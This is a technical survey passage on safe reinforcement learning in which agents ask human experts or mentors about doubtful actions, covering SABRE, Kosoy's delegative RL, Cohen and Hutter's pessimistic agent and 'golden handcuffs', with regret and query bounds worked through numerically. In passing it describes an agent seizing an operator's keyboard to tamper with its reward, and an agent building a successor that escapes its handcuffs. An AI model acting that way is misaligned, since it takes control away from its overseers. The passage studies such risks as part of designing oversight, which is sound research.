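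A filter can sit between the learning algorithm and the robot's motors and replace any action not known to be safe with the fallback action. A designer can therefore use an ordinary learning algorithm that does not account for safety.

SABRE uses *H* rounds because the robot can reach some states only by passing through others. Suppose a doorway has a raised threshold, and a cord lies on the floor of the room behind it. Until the expert has said whether crossing the threshold is safe, no policy in the set takes the robot into the room, so it cannot reach the cord to ask about it. Each round extends the robot's knowledge by at least one step, until it covers a full episode.

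### Why chasing reward is not enough

A simpler method would optimise the cleaning reward from the start, switch to the fallback in any disputed state, and ask about that state after the episode. This method is as safe as SABRE, but its reward and query count are problems.

Let *U* be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting a disputed state during an episode. Bennett and colleagues prove that

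$$\text{loss against the best safe policy}\;\le\;\text{loss against the best policy known to be safe}\;+\;H\,U.$$

This is because the best safe policy can be changed to switch to the fallback in every disputed state, and the changed policy is known to be safe. It differs from the original in at most a fraction *U* of episodes, and each of those episodes loses at most *H*, because a step earns at most 1. With *H* = 20 and *U* = 0.001, the second term is 0.02.

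The simpler method does nothing to reduce *U*. A robot that earns a decent reward in the living room has no reason to approach the disputed doorway, even if the best safe policy would clean both rooms.

The simpler method also has no bound on queries. The proofs for CAL assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, but a robot that changes its policy after every episode also changes which states it visits, and each change may bring new disputes. SABRE runs one policy for *m* episodes at a time, so the usual argument applies to each batch. The SABRE paper leaves open whether the simpler method has a guarantee in some special settings.

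### How many episodes and rulings it takes

The theorem needs two further kinds of assumption. One is that the learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward in a limited number of episodes. The others limit how complicated the problem is:

- A set of $d_\Pi$ safe policies must together visit any group of states at least as often as any other safe policy does. In an MDP with *S* states, *S* policies are enough.
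- The disagreement coefficient must be at most $d_\theta$ under every safe policy.
- The candidate rules must have a finite VC dimension $d_{VC}$, a measure of how flexible they are. For a finite set it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules.

Let ε be the allowed loss in total reward per episode compared with the best safe policy, δ the probability of failure and *A* the number of actions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, SABRE needs

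$$\text{episodes}\lesssim\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon}\,C+H\,d_\Pi\,n\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{H^2}\right),\qquad \text{queries}\lesssim A\,H^2\log\!\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)C,$$

where $C=d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{VC}\log(1/\delta)$ and *n* is the number of episodes the learning algorithm needs for a given accuracy. For episodes of 20 steps, the parts that depend on *H* and ε are as follows.

| Allowed loss ε | $H^4/\varepsilon$ (episodes) | $H^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ (queries) |
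|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600,000 | 921 |
| 0.01 | 16,000,000 | 1,842 |
| 0.001 | 160,000,000 | 2,763 |

Going from ε = 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the episode term by 100 and the query term by 3. (The proof contains a second factor of log(1/ε), which the simplified bound leaves out. With it, the query term grows by up to 9.)

The number of queries grows so slowly because rarer disputes take more episodes to find but no more rulings to settle. Suppose 50 rulings are enough to halve the chance of meeting a disputed state. If the robot meets such a state once in 100 episodes, it needs about 5,000 episodes to collect 50 rulings. If it meets one only once in 1,000 episodes, it needs about 50,000 episodes, but still only 50 rulings. The number of halvings grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the number of queries does too.

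The learning algorithm itself can require many more than $H^4/\varepsilon$ episodes. With UCB-VI, a standard algorithm for small MDPs, the total number of episodes grows as $H^8/\varepsilon^2$. Making ε 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many episodes. Doubling the episode length takes 256 times as many, but only quadruples the query bound. SABRE therefore uses a lot of robot time, even though it takes little of the owner's.

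### The experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small simulation with four actions and five steps per episode. One path earns up to 2.8 points per episode, but its states reveal the safety rule slowly. A second path loses a point per step but reveals the rule much faster. The fallback action leads to a state where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE never took an unsafe action. Its reward was negative at first because it explored the losing path, but it ended with a nearly optimal policy. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that ignored the constraint, reached a similar reward more directly but took many unsafe actions along the way.

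SABRE asked for rulings on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. At that rate, an agent that takes 35,000 actions in a run would need about 70 rulings, or 280 if the pairs encountered include actions that were available but not taken.

The authors call this a proof of concept, and it tests the implementation more than the assumptions. The true rule was among the candidates, the simulated expert never erred, and the agent knew a safe action from the start. Under those conditions, the theory already rules out unsafe actions. The near-optimal reward is more informative because the theorem did not guarantee it. PPO has no proven efficiency, and SABRE trained only one exploration policy per round, while the theorem's formula requires more than a thousand even for ε = 0.1.

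### What one wrong ruling does

Suppose the robot moves forward 35 cm at a time, and each candidate rule sets a different minimum distance from the stairs at which moving forward is safe, from 10 cm to 100 cm in steps of 10 cm. The true minimum is 40 cm.

At 65 cm, the owner correctly says that moving forward is safe. This leaves the limits from 10 to 60 cm. The robot moves forward, stops at 30 cm and asks about that position after the session. The owner misjudges the photo and answers "safe". SABRE now discards every limit above 30 cm, including the true one. Moving forward from 30 cm is safe under all three remaining limits, so the robot may drive over the edge the next time it gets there.

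SABRE would never discover the mistake, because it asks only about disputed actions and this one is no longer in dispute. Later answers may not reveal it either. For example, if the owner correctly says that 25 cm is unsafe, the limit of 30 cm still fits every answer.

The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If the owner had wrongly called 65 cm unsafe, the robot would have kept farther from the stairs than necessary and left some floor dirty. But with more complicated rules, a wrong "unsafe" answer can remove the true rule and leave only rules that permit some other dangerous action.

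An expert who errs on 1% of questions has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100. Asking three such experts and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 3% if their mistakes are independent, but it triples the number of queries. A majority vote does not help if all three misread the photo in the same way.

### Fallbacks, missing rules and resets

The guarantee can also fail when every ruling is correct. Suppose a robot can safely come within 40 cm of the stairs on carpet but must stay at least 60 cm away on a polished floor, where its wheels slip. If every candidate rule uses distance alone, a correct ruling of "safe" at 50 cm on carpet leads SABRE to treat 50 cm as certainly safe on the polished floor too. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on the candidate set a major limitation. Designers can add rules that take the floor into account, but a more flexible set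 has a higher VC dimension and usually needs more queries.

The fallback has to be safe in every state the agent can reach, since the agent may need it anywhere. That is easy to provide for a vacuum cleaner but hard for a car, which cannot safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway. The SABRE paper suggests that an expert could take control instead. That would work, but the expert would then have to be available during the episode, and asking between episodes was supposed to avoid that.

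Other work on safe learning starts from a similar assumption. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin, because without such a policy, deploying arbitrary policies could violate the constraint. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that in many such papers the agent knows the size of this margin and uses it to explore aggressively some of the time. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10, the fallback policy costs 6 and no policy costs more than 50. The agent can then run an unknown policy 9% of the time and keep its expected cost within the limit. SABRE doesn't need a margin, but it can't explore this way because its constraint applies to each action.

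SABRE also depends on resets, so an agent that is never reset needs a different design. Because the owner puts the robot back on its dock after each session, a robot that stops in front of a disputed doorway loses only the rest of that episode. The resets also let it run the same policy many times from the same starting conditions.

### Successors that allow for noise or give up the guarantee

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the assumption that rulings are always right. Their evaluators are more likely to answer "safe" the further a response is on the safe side of the limit. If 73% of them say "safe", the usual formula puts the response 1 point on the safe side, since $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.73$. The share of "safe" answers therefore indicates how far a response is from the limit, which a single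 noise-free ruling cannot do.

The agent starts from a policy known to be safe and adjusts it in small steps. A penalty that grows without limit near the constraint boundary pushes the policy back, and no step may use more than half of the remaining safety margin. With high probability, every policy the agent runs satisfies the constraint, including the slightly altered ones it uses to find the direction of the next step.

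This takes an enormous number of answers. The bound on human queries grows like $1/\varepsilon^8$, so going from ε = 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies it by $10^{16}$, compared with a factor of 3 for SABRE. In a test on a language model with only eight trainable parameters, 256 simulated evaluators each judged the safety of 1,024 responses per round for 300 rounds. The total was about 79 million judgments, too many for people to supply in practice.

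In the test, the agent's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74 without any unsafe policy during training. A rival method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies during training violated the constraint. "Safe" is a weaker condition here than in SABRE because the constraint applies to a policy's average, so a policy that satisfies it can still produce some harmful responses.

Chirra and colleagues give up the guarantee to handle larger problems. Their evaluator watches a whole run, or a segment of one, and calls it unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The agent asks only about runs that contain enough states it has not shown the evaluator before, so it asks less often as it runs out of new states. This rule needs no candidate set, but it can use queries on new states whose safety is obvious.

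In one comparison, the query rule made about 1,950 queries and learned better than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000. The learned costs tend to be too high, because safe states that often appear in unsafe runs look unsafe. The agent violates the safety constraints during training, and in the driving tests the untrained policy was so dangerous that the evaluator had to label each state separately. All the evaluators were programs.

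Other designs change what the person does. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers repeated queries to human labellers during training too expensive, and asks the person only to stop the robot when a run becomes unsafe. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the agent requests demonstrations where it is most uncertain about the constraint.

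### Breaking the rule in simulation

An agent that learns in a simulator can try unsafe options without hurting anyone. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, consider a manufacturer choosing one of several controllers for a self-driving car. The manufacturer can compute each controller's travel time, but only people can judge whether the ride feels safe and comfortable. Each query returns a noisy numeric score for one controller, and only the final choice has to satisfy the safety and comfort constraint.

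Their algorithm, ACOL, focuses its queries on controllers whose safety is uncertain and that would be better than the best one known to be safe. Once a controller that takes 12 minutes is known to be safe, ACOL can skip every slower one. It stops when there are no faster candidates whose safety is uncertain. SABRE is less selective because it isn't given the rewards in advance and doesn't use them to guide exploration. It asks the expert about disputed states wherever a safe policy might go, including rooms that are hardly worth cleaning.

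In the worst case, ACOL needs on the order of $d/C^2$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. Here *d* is the number of features and *C* is the distance between the constraint limit and the option closest to it. With ten features, $d/C^2$ is 1,000 for *C* = 0.1 and 4,000 for *C* = 0.05.

The paper also explains why its method learns a constraint instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. In one simulated scenario, three vehicles block the road. The controller trained with a penalty tries to squeeze between them to keep up its speed, while the constrained controller stops.

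*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case in which the agent must also learn the rewards. Its algorithm, BESIDE, may sample unsafe options while it learns, and its final choice may exceed the safety limit by a small tolerance. BESIDE can reject an option by showing that it is unsafe or that it is worse than a safe one, whichever is easier. For example, it can quickly reject an option as unsafe if its reward is nearly the best but it is far over the limit. When an option is barely over the limit but earns very little, BESIDE can quickly reject it for its low reward without determining whether it is safe.

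### Constraints observed on every round

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024), the agent doesn't decide when to ask. After every action, it receives noisy feedback on how close that action was to the limit, without having to query an expert. But it must satisfy the constraint in every round, including the first, so it needs an initial set of actions known to be safe.

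The agent keeps a pessimistic set of actions that are safe under every plausible rule, much like SABRE's set of policies, and an optimistic set of actions that are safe under at least one. An ordinary learning algorithm recommends an action from the optimistic set, and the agent converts it into one from the pessimistic set. For linear constraints, it can do this by scaling the action down. If the recommended dose is 10 mg and only doses up to 6 mg are certain to be safe, the agent gives about 6 mg, and the patient's reaction helps show whether more would be safe. Regret then grows like $\sqrt T$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ in the best earlier result for this setting.

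*Safety by Design* gets its initial safe set from the model. A drug's harm and benefit both shrink to zero as the dose does, so a dose of zero is always safe, and known limits on toxicity imply that a small range of positive doses is also safe.

Scaling down works because the effects of a small dose provide information about a larger one. Suppose the clinic has two unrelated drugs and knows only that drug A is safe. Giving A reveals nothing about B, so an agent that must never risk a violation can never try B, and its regret grows linearly if B is safe and better. Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version of this limit. SABRE's agent avoids the limit because it can ask the expert about B without giving B to anyone.

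## Bayesian agents that hand doubtful decisions to an expert

SABRE's robot returns to its dock after every session, but if a program running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve, nobody can restore the plant to its earlier state. Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Such a program needs an expert, such as an experienced operator, who can take over before it acts.

In two Bayesian designs for this situation, the agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every step. The hypotheses determine what an observation in one state implies about another, so neither design needs the measure of similarity between states that distance-based query rules use.

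### Delegating unless every hypothesis permits the action

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, a query hands over a single action. The operator chooses and carries out the action, and the agent sees what it was and which state it led to. The agent knows the possible states and their rewards. Each of its *N* hypotheses combines a transition rule for the plant with a rule for the operator, which gives the operator's probability of taking each action in each state. All *N* start out equally likely. The agent then does the following:

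1. At the start of each interval of *m* steps, it samples a hypothesis according to the current probabilities and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. At each step, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If every surviving hypothesis gives the operator some chance of taking that action in this state, the agent takes it. If even one puts the chance at zero, the agent delegates.
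3. It updates the probabilities and permanently drops any hypothesis that has fallen below a cut-off η.

Suppose the policy recommends opening a valve, the cut-off is 0.01, and three hypotheses survive.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Operator's chance of opening the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Opening it raises output | 0.60 | 20% |
| Opening it changes nothing | 0.38 | 50% |
| Opening it wrecks the plant | 0.02 | 0% |

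The agent delegates because of the third hypothesis. If the operator opens the valve, that hypothesis is wrong, and the agent can open the valve itself the next time it is in this state. If the operator leaves the valve shut, the probability of the third hypothesis rises only to about 0.03, because the operator often leaves it shut under the other two hypotheses as well. With a cut-off of 0.05, the agent would already have dropped the third hypothesis and opened the valve. Kosoy accepts such risks because an agent that never dropped a hypothesis might never stop delegating.

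### What the operator has to get right

The operator must never take an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, which rules out entering traps. In every state, the operator must also have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, explains that a previous version needed a much stronger condition, under which the optimal action had to be the expert's most likely choice.

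Under the first condition, an action cannot lead into a trap if the true hypothesis gives the operator any chance of taking it. The agent's check therefore prevents the agent from ever entering a trap on its own while the true hypothesis is still on its list.

The second condition is weak enough that the agent can end up far better than its expert. For example, if a pump has five harmless settings and the operator picks one at random, the operator picks the best setting only 20% of the time, which still satisfies the condition for ε = 0.1. An agent that always delegated would do no better, and its regret would grow linearly. Kosoy's agent learns from the operator which settings are permissible, and from the rewards which one is best. SAGE ignores rewards, so it could not distinguish between the five settings.

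"Never" has to be taken literally, though. Suppose the operator opens the dangerous valve by mistake once in a million times, and every hypothesis allows for this. The check in step 2 tests only whether the probability is above zero, so it would let the agent open the valve whenever a mistaken hypothesis recommended it.

### Why the agent delegates less and less

Every delegation gives the agent a minimum amount of information on average. When it delegates because of a planned action, the sampled hypothesis has a probability of at least η and gives the operator a chance of more than ε of taking that action. At least one other hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, puts the chance at zero. The operator's choice is therefore evidence for one or the other. Kosoy proves that the expected information is at least

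$$\eta\,\ln\!\big(1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon-1}\big),$$

which is about 0.038η for ε = 0.1. Identifying one of ten equally likely hypotheses takes ln 10, or 2.3, in the same units. With η = 0.01, the agent therefore delegates at most about 6,100 times on average, however long it runs.

The cut-off also creates a risk that the agent drops the true hypothesis and so loses its protection against traps. The probability of this is at most η(*N* − 1), or 9% in the example. Reducing η to 0.001 lowers this bound to 0.9% but raises the limit on delegations to about 61,000.

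### How long before the regret bound means anything

Kosoy's agent has no fixed horizon *T*. Instead, a reward *n* steps ahead counts $g^n$ times as much as one now, where the discount factor *g* is slightly below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − *g*) plays the role of the horizon, so *g* = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. Averaged over the hypotheses, and as a fraction of the largest possible total reward, regret is at most a constant times

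$$\eta N+\frac{t}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-g)\,m\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-g)\,m\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big),$$

where *A* is the number of actions and *t* measures how sensitive the attainable reward is to the discount factor. Roughly, a mistake the agent can recover from costs it *t* steps' worth of reward.

The first term accounts for the risk of dropping the true hypothesis, and the second is the loss from changing plans every *m* steps. The third is the reward lost by planning for wrong hypotheses. The last accounts for the intervals in which the agent delegated, because the operator may act poorly in them.

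The best choice is to let η shrink like $(1-g)^{1/4}$ and *m* grow like $(1-g)^{-1/4}$. Total regret then grows like $(1-g)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations like $(1-g)^{-1/4}$. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer raises the regret bound 1,000-fold and the delegation bound only tenfold. The designer has to choose the horizon in advance, because η and *m* depend on it.

These rates look good, but the constants are large. For any one hypothesis, the bound on total regret is

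$$C\,\Big(N^6\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big)(t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-g)^{-3/4}.$$

With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and *t* = 10, the expression in the large brackets is about 380 million. Total regret can never exceed 1/(1 − *g*), so if the unknown constant *C* is 1, the bound is uninformative until 1/(1 − *g*) passes 380 million steps, which is 12 years for a controller that acts once a second. Guaranteeing 90% of the attainable reward requires a horizon 10,000 times longer. At that length, with a probability of at least 80%, the agent delegates fewer than two of every million steps to the operator.

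Kosoy's paper leaves *C* unspecified, although an earlier post, *more precise regret bound for drl*, notes that it can be made explicit.

Most of the 380 million steps come from the factor $N^6$, and most of that factor comes from requiring a separate guarantee for every hypothesis. Kosoy obtains this guarantee by multiplying the average regret by *N*, which multiplies the required horizon by $N^4$. If the ten hypotheses are equally likely and only the average matters, the same arithmetic gives about 38,000 steps. A chemical plant would still need many more than ten hypotheses.

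### An agent that plans for the worst credible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models. These models may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent need never see the same state twice. The agent also keeps a separate list of models of the expert, whom they call a mentor.

The agent adds up the probabilities of its world models, starting with the most probable, until the total exceeds a level β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models it has included.

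| World model | Probability | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The probabilities of the first three models add up to 0.97, so these models are the credible ones. Among them, the worst value is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent picks B, although A is better on average. With β = 0.85, only the first two models would count and the agent would pick A.

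An agent this cautious has little reason to explore, so it relies on the mentor for new ideas. At each step, it samples one world model and one mentor model according to their probabilities and computes how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds the pessimistic value of its own plan by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if the pessimistic value of its plan is zero, which means that every plan could end in the worst possible way.

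In the example, say the sampled mentor would earn 0.7, which is 0.2 more than plan B's pessimistic value. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 10%. This probability rises with the amount the mentor might add.

### Why deferral fades

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, and that every reward the agent observes is above some positive minimum.

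The argument is by contradiction. Suppose some pair of a world model and a mentor model stays plausible and keeps predicting more reward than the agent's own plan earns. The agent then keeps deferring to the mentor with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, which repeatedly tests the prediction. Either the predicted reward fails to appear and the pair becomes implausible, or the agent learns to earn the reward itself.

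The number of queries therefore grows sublinearly, but the theorem gives no rate, and the frequency of queries could decline extremely slowly. The agent decides anew at every step whether to defer. If a strategy yields reward only after 20 steps and the agent defers 10% of the time, it sees the mentor carry out the whole strategy about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current state, and Plaut and colleagues object to this kind of measure. An agent that wrecked the plant in its first week would still pass, so protection against irreversible harm has to come from a different theorem.

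### Avoiding bad events without a definition of "bad"

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make a given event happen unless the mentor has already made it happen. An event here is any condition on the history up to and including the latest action, such as "both coolant valves are shut".

For every world model, the agent's list also contains an altered copy that is identical until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative probability. If the altered copy of the true model is among the credible models, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a plan that avoids the event, or defers to the expert if there is none.

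The list contains such a copy for every event that is simple enough to check, so nobody has to tell the agent about coolant valves. The agent avoids all of these events, good or bad, until the mentor has caused them. This also protects against harms that the mentor wouldn't recognise. An operator may never have shut both valves, even if they couldn't explain why doing so is dangerous, whereas SABRE's expert has to give the right answer when asked.

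Let *w* be the initial probability of the true world model, and let the altered copy for an event *E* start out $c_E$ times as likely. The agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}.$$

With *w* = 0.01 and $c_E$ = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999, so the agent must take seriously almost every model it has not ruled out. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise *w* considerably. If *w* came close to 1, β = 0.99999 would be enough.

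The theorem also requires the model list to contain the altered copies, so checking whether *E* has occurred must take only a limited amount of computation. Under a similar condition, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism would also discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator types in a score for the agent's work. In one model, reward is the number typed, and in another it is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent may find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to test which model is right. A pessimistic agent that finds both models credible judges this plan by the second, in which the operator's anger means low reward.

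### Can the pessimistic agent beat its mentor?

The agent can outperform its mentor in a toy example. The mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that, at every level of pessimism, the agent in the long run picks heads strictly more than half the time and therefore earns more than the mentor.

There is no general theorem of this kind. For complex environments, Cohen and Hutter suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns. This seems plausible for routine inefficiencies, but the safety theorem works against improvements that require something unprecedented. Kosoy's agent has a stronger guarantee here because its regret is relative to the best policy,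 but unlike the pessimistic agent, it needs the operator to take the optimal action occasionally.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) is a simpler successor that replaces the worst-case calculation with an ordinary average. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

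The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. If a total loss from now on has probability *p*, that value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*, so with *L* = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover. An unprecedented event triggers it because some of the agent's models predict disaster from that moment on, and past data cannot refute them.

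The safety guarantee no longer depends on luck or on the prior probability of the true world. If *L* is at least $2^{K+C}$, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and *C* is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The expected number of these safety handovers is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-g}\,\ln\frac1w,$$

which does not grow with the length of the run. For *L* = 999, *g* = 0.99 and *w* = 0.001 it is about 690,000. An event that takes one more bit to describe doubles the required *L*, and with it this limit.

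To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands over control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step *t*. The mentor then keeps control for $\ln t/(6(1-g))$ steps, long enough to show where a strategy leads. These demonstrations make a rate possible. Ignoring logarithms, the agent is nearly as good as its best mentor in all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first *T* steps, and the demonstrations take up about $T^{2/3}$ steps.

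For *g* = 0.99, the schedule leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 25% around step one billion. The performance bound, which limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, is looser still. With one mentor and the same values of *L* and *w*, it exceeds the largest possible sum until *T* reaches about $4\times10^{22}$. A smaller *L* would help a great deal but would protect only against simpler events.

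Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve results that its mentors cannot. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop that successor.

The same caution can limit an agent that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, considers agents that earn reward but are penalised for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary Bayesian imitation gives some probability to odd actions that it cannot rule out, and the agent can exploit them. A pessimistic imitation withholds that probability, so the agent may ask for help instead of acting. Cohen and colleagues summarise the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do".

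### If the true world is not on the list

Like SABRE's guarantee, all of these assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. If the operator opens a valve only when a certain gauge reads low and no hypothesis includes the gauge, Kosoy's agent may open the valve when the gauge reads high. The error is more obvious if the operator does something that every surviving hypothesis rules out, because the update then divides by zero and the algorithm's behaviour is undefined.

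The model of the expert can be wrong too. According to *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an expert who makes occasional mistakes only slows a Bayesian learner down. If an adversary supplies a large enough share of the expert's data, the learner becomes confidently wrong and its regret grows linearly.

Cohen and Hutter respond by making the list enormous. It can include every world whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below, which they think makes the assumption harmless. Kosoy disagrees in a later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), because a realistic agent can only use hypotheses that it has the computing power to simulate, and the real world is unlikely to be one of them. Even the list of all computable worlds leaves out any world that contains another agent of this idealised kind, because such an agent is not computable.

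Kosoy's own answer to the missing-world problem is infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified and the agent plans for the worst case in those parts. This approach gives up the protection against traps. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, neither the classical theory nor the infra-Bayesian one has a good model of what an agent should do when there may be traps. Combining an infra-Bayesian agent with a trap-avoiding expert would be natural, but none of this work provides a guarantee for that combination.

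### If the computation is too hard

Kosoy's agent has an easy calculation at each step: it looks up an action and checks it against *N* hypotheses. Finding the policy that is best on average over all the hypotheses would be much harder. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when there are traps, even approximating this policy is NP-hard for a handful of deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy's agent avoids this problem by planning for one hypothesis at a time and leaving doubtful actions to the operator.

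The difficulty returns with realistic models, which need a huge number of states. Twenty on/off switches have about a million combinations. Kosoy hopes to find a language for hypotheses that is expressive enough for the real world but still allows efficient planning. The overview also proposes starting from actions known to be safe, using them to discover more safe actions, and comparing the agent only with the best policy that can be found this way. SABRE expands its set of safe policies in much the same way.

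The pessimistic agent is far less practical. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by evaluating every possible future up to a certain length. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, *g* = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the algorithm has to look 459 steps ahead and evaluate about $10^{414}$ futures. They accept this intractability in exchange for their result, and hope that the result will still hold for good approximations to Bayesian reasoning. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable either, but they suggest that neural networks may already approximate the kind of prediction it needs.

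*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what such an approximation would preserve in a finite-horizon version of the golden-handcuffs agent. Let *b* be a limit on how far the learned predictor's probabilities can be from the ideal ones over a whole run. If planning is exact, the agent with the learned predictor is certain to make the same decision about deferring as the ideal agent only if the ideal value is more than (*L* + 1)*b* from the threshold. With *L* = 999 and *b* = 0.001, that margin is 1. The threshold is −1 and no plan can be worth more than 1, so an error of a tenth of a percent makes the decision uncertain over half the range above the threshold.

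Raising the threshold by the same margin ensures that the learned agent defers whenever the ideal one would, but it also leads to more queries. The limit on the error is weakest for situations that are rare or absent in training, which is where it matters most. In a situation that arises in one training run out of 1,000, the allowed error can be 1,000 times the overall limit. For situations that never arise in training, there is no guarantee.

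The learned agent would not necessarily be safe even if it deferred exactly when the ideal agent does. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely worlds and two actions, where the first action succeeds only in the first world and the second only in the second. The ideal agent is indifferent and takes the first action by convention, but a tiny prediction error makes the learned agent prefer the second. Neither defers, because both expect a good enough result, and in the first world only the learned agent fails.

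## Asking for help when one error is catastrophic

A program that screens chest X-rays rarely sees the same spot twice. A Bayesian query rule would protect patients only if its hypotheses included the true theory of how spots relate to disease. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) instead uses distances between cases. Its agent asks an expert, called the mentor, when no similar past case supports the action it is about to take.

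Suppose the program can either ignore a spot or order a biopsy. Ignoring the wrong spot may let a cancer grow until it is untreatable, and a biopsy occasionally has fatal complications. Plaut and colleagues call irreparable harm like this a catastrophe. In each round, the program sees one spot and either acts alone or asks a radiologist and follows the radiologist's choice.

### Multiplying the chances

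The payoff in a round, $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$, is the probability that action $y_t$ on input $x_t$ avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is the probability that the whole run avoids catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's choices, because in practice an agent can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

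If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's choice for input *x*, the regret is

$$R_T=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

With a regret of 0.01, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-0.01}$ times the mentor's, or about 1% lower. With a regret of 3, it is about 5% of the mentor's.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. If regret grew like $\sqrt T$, the total over a million rounds would be 1,000, and the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though it would add an average risk of only 1 in 1,000 per round. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as *T* grows. An earlier forum post, *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, achieved only sublinear regret for a related problem.

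The logarithms matter when the mentor is fallible. A radiologist who causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 cases has almost no chance of getting through a million cases without one. If regret were the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, even a reckless agent would have a regret near zero, but with logarithms its regret is still large.

When all payoffs are close to 1, the regret nearly equals the sum of the extra risks. For example, ten errors that each add a risk of 0.001 give a regret of about 0.01.

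### How much a similar case tells the agent

The agent can use an old answer in a new case because of an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For some constant *L* and any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

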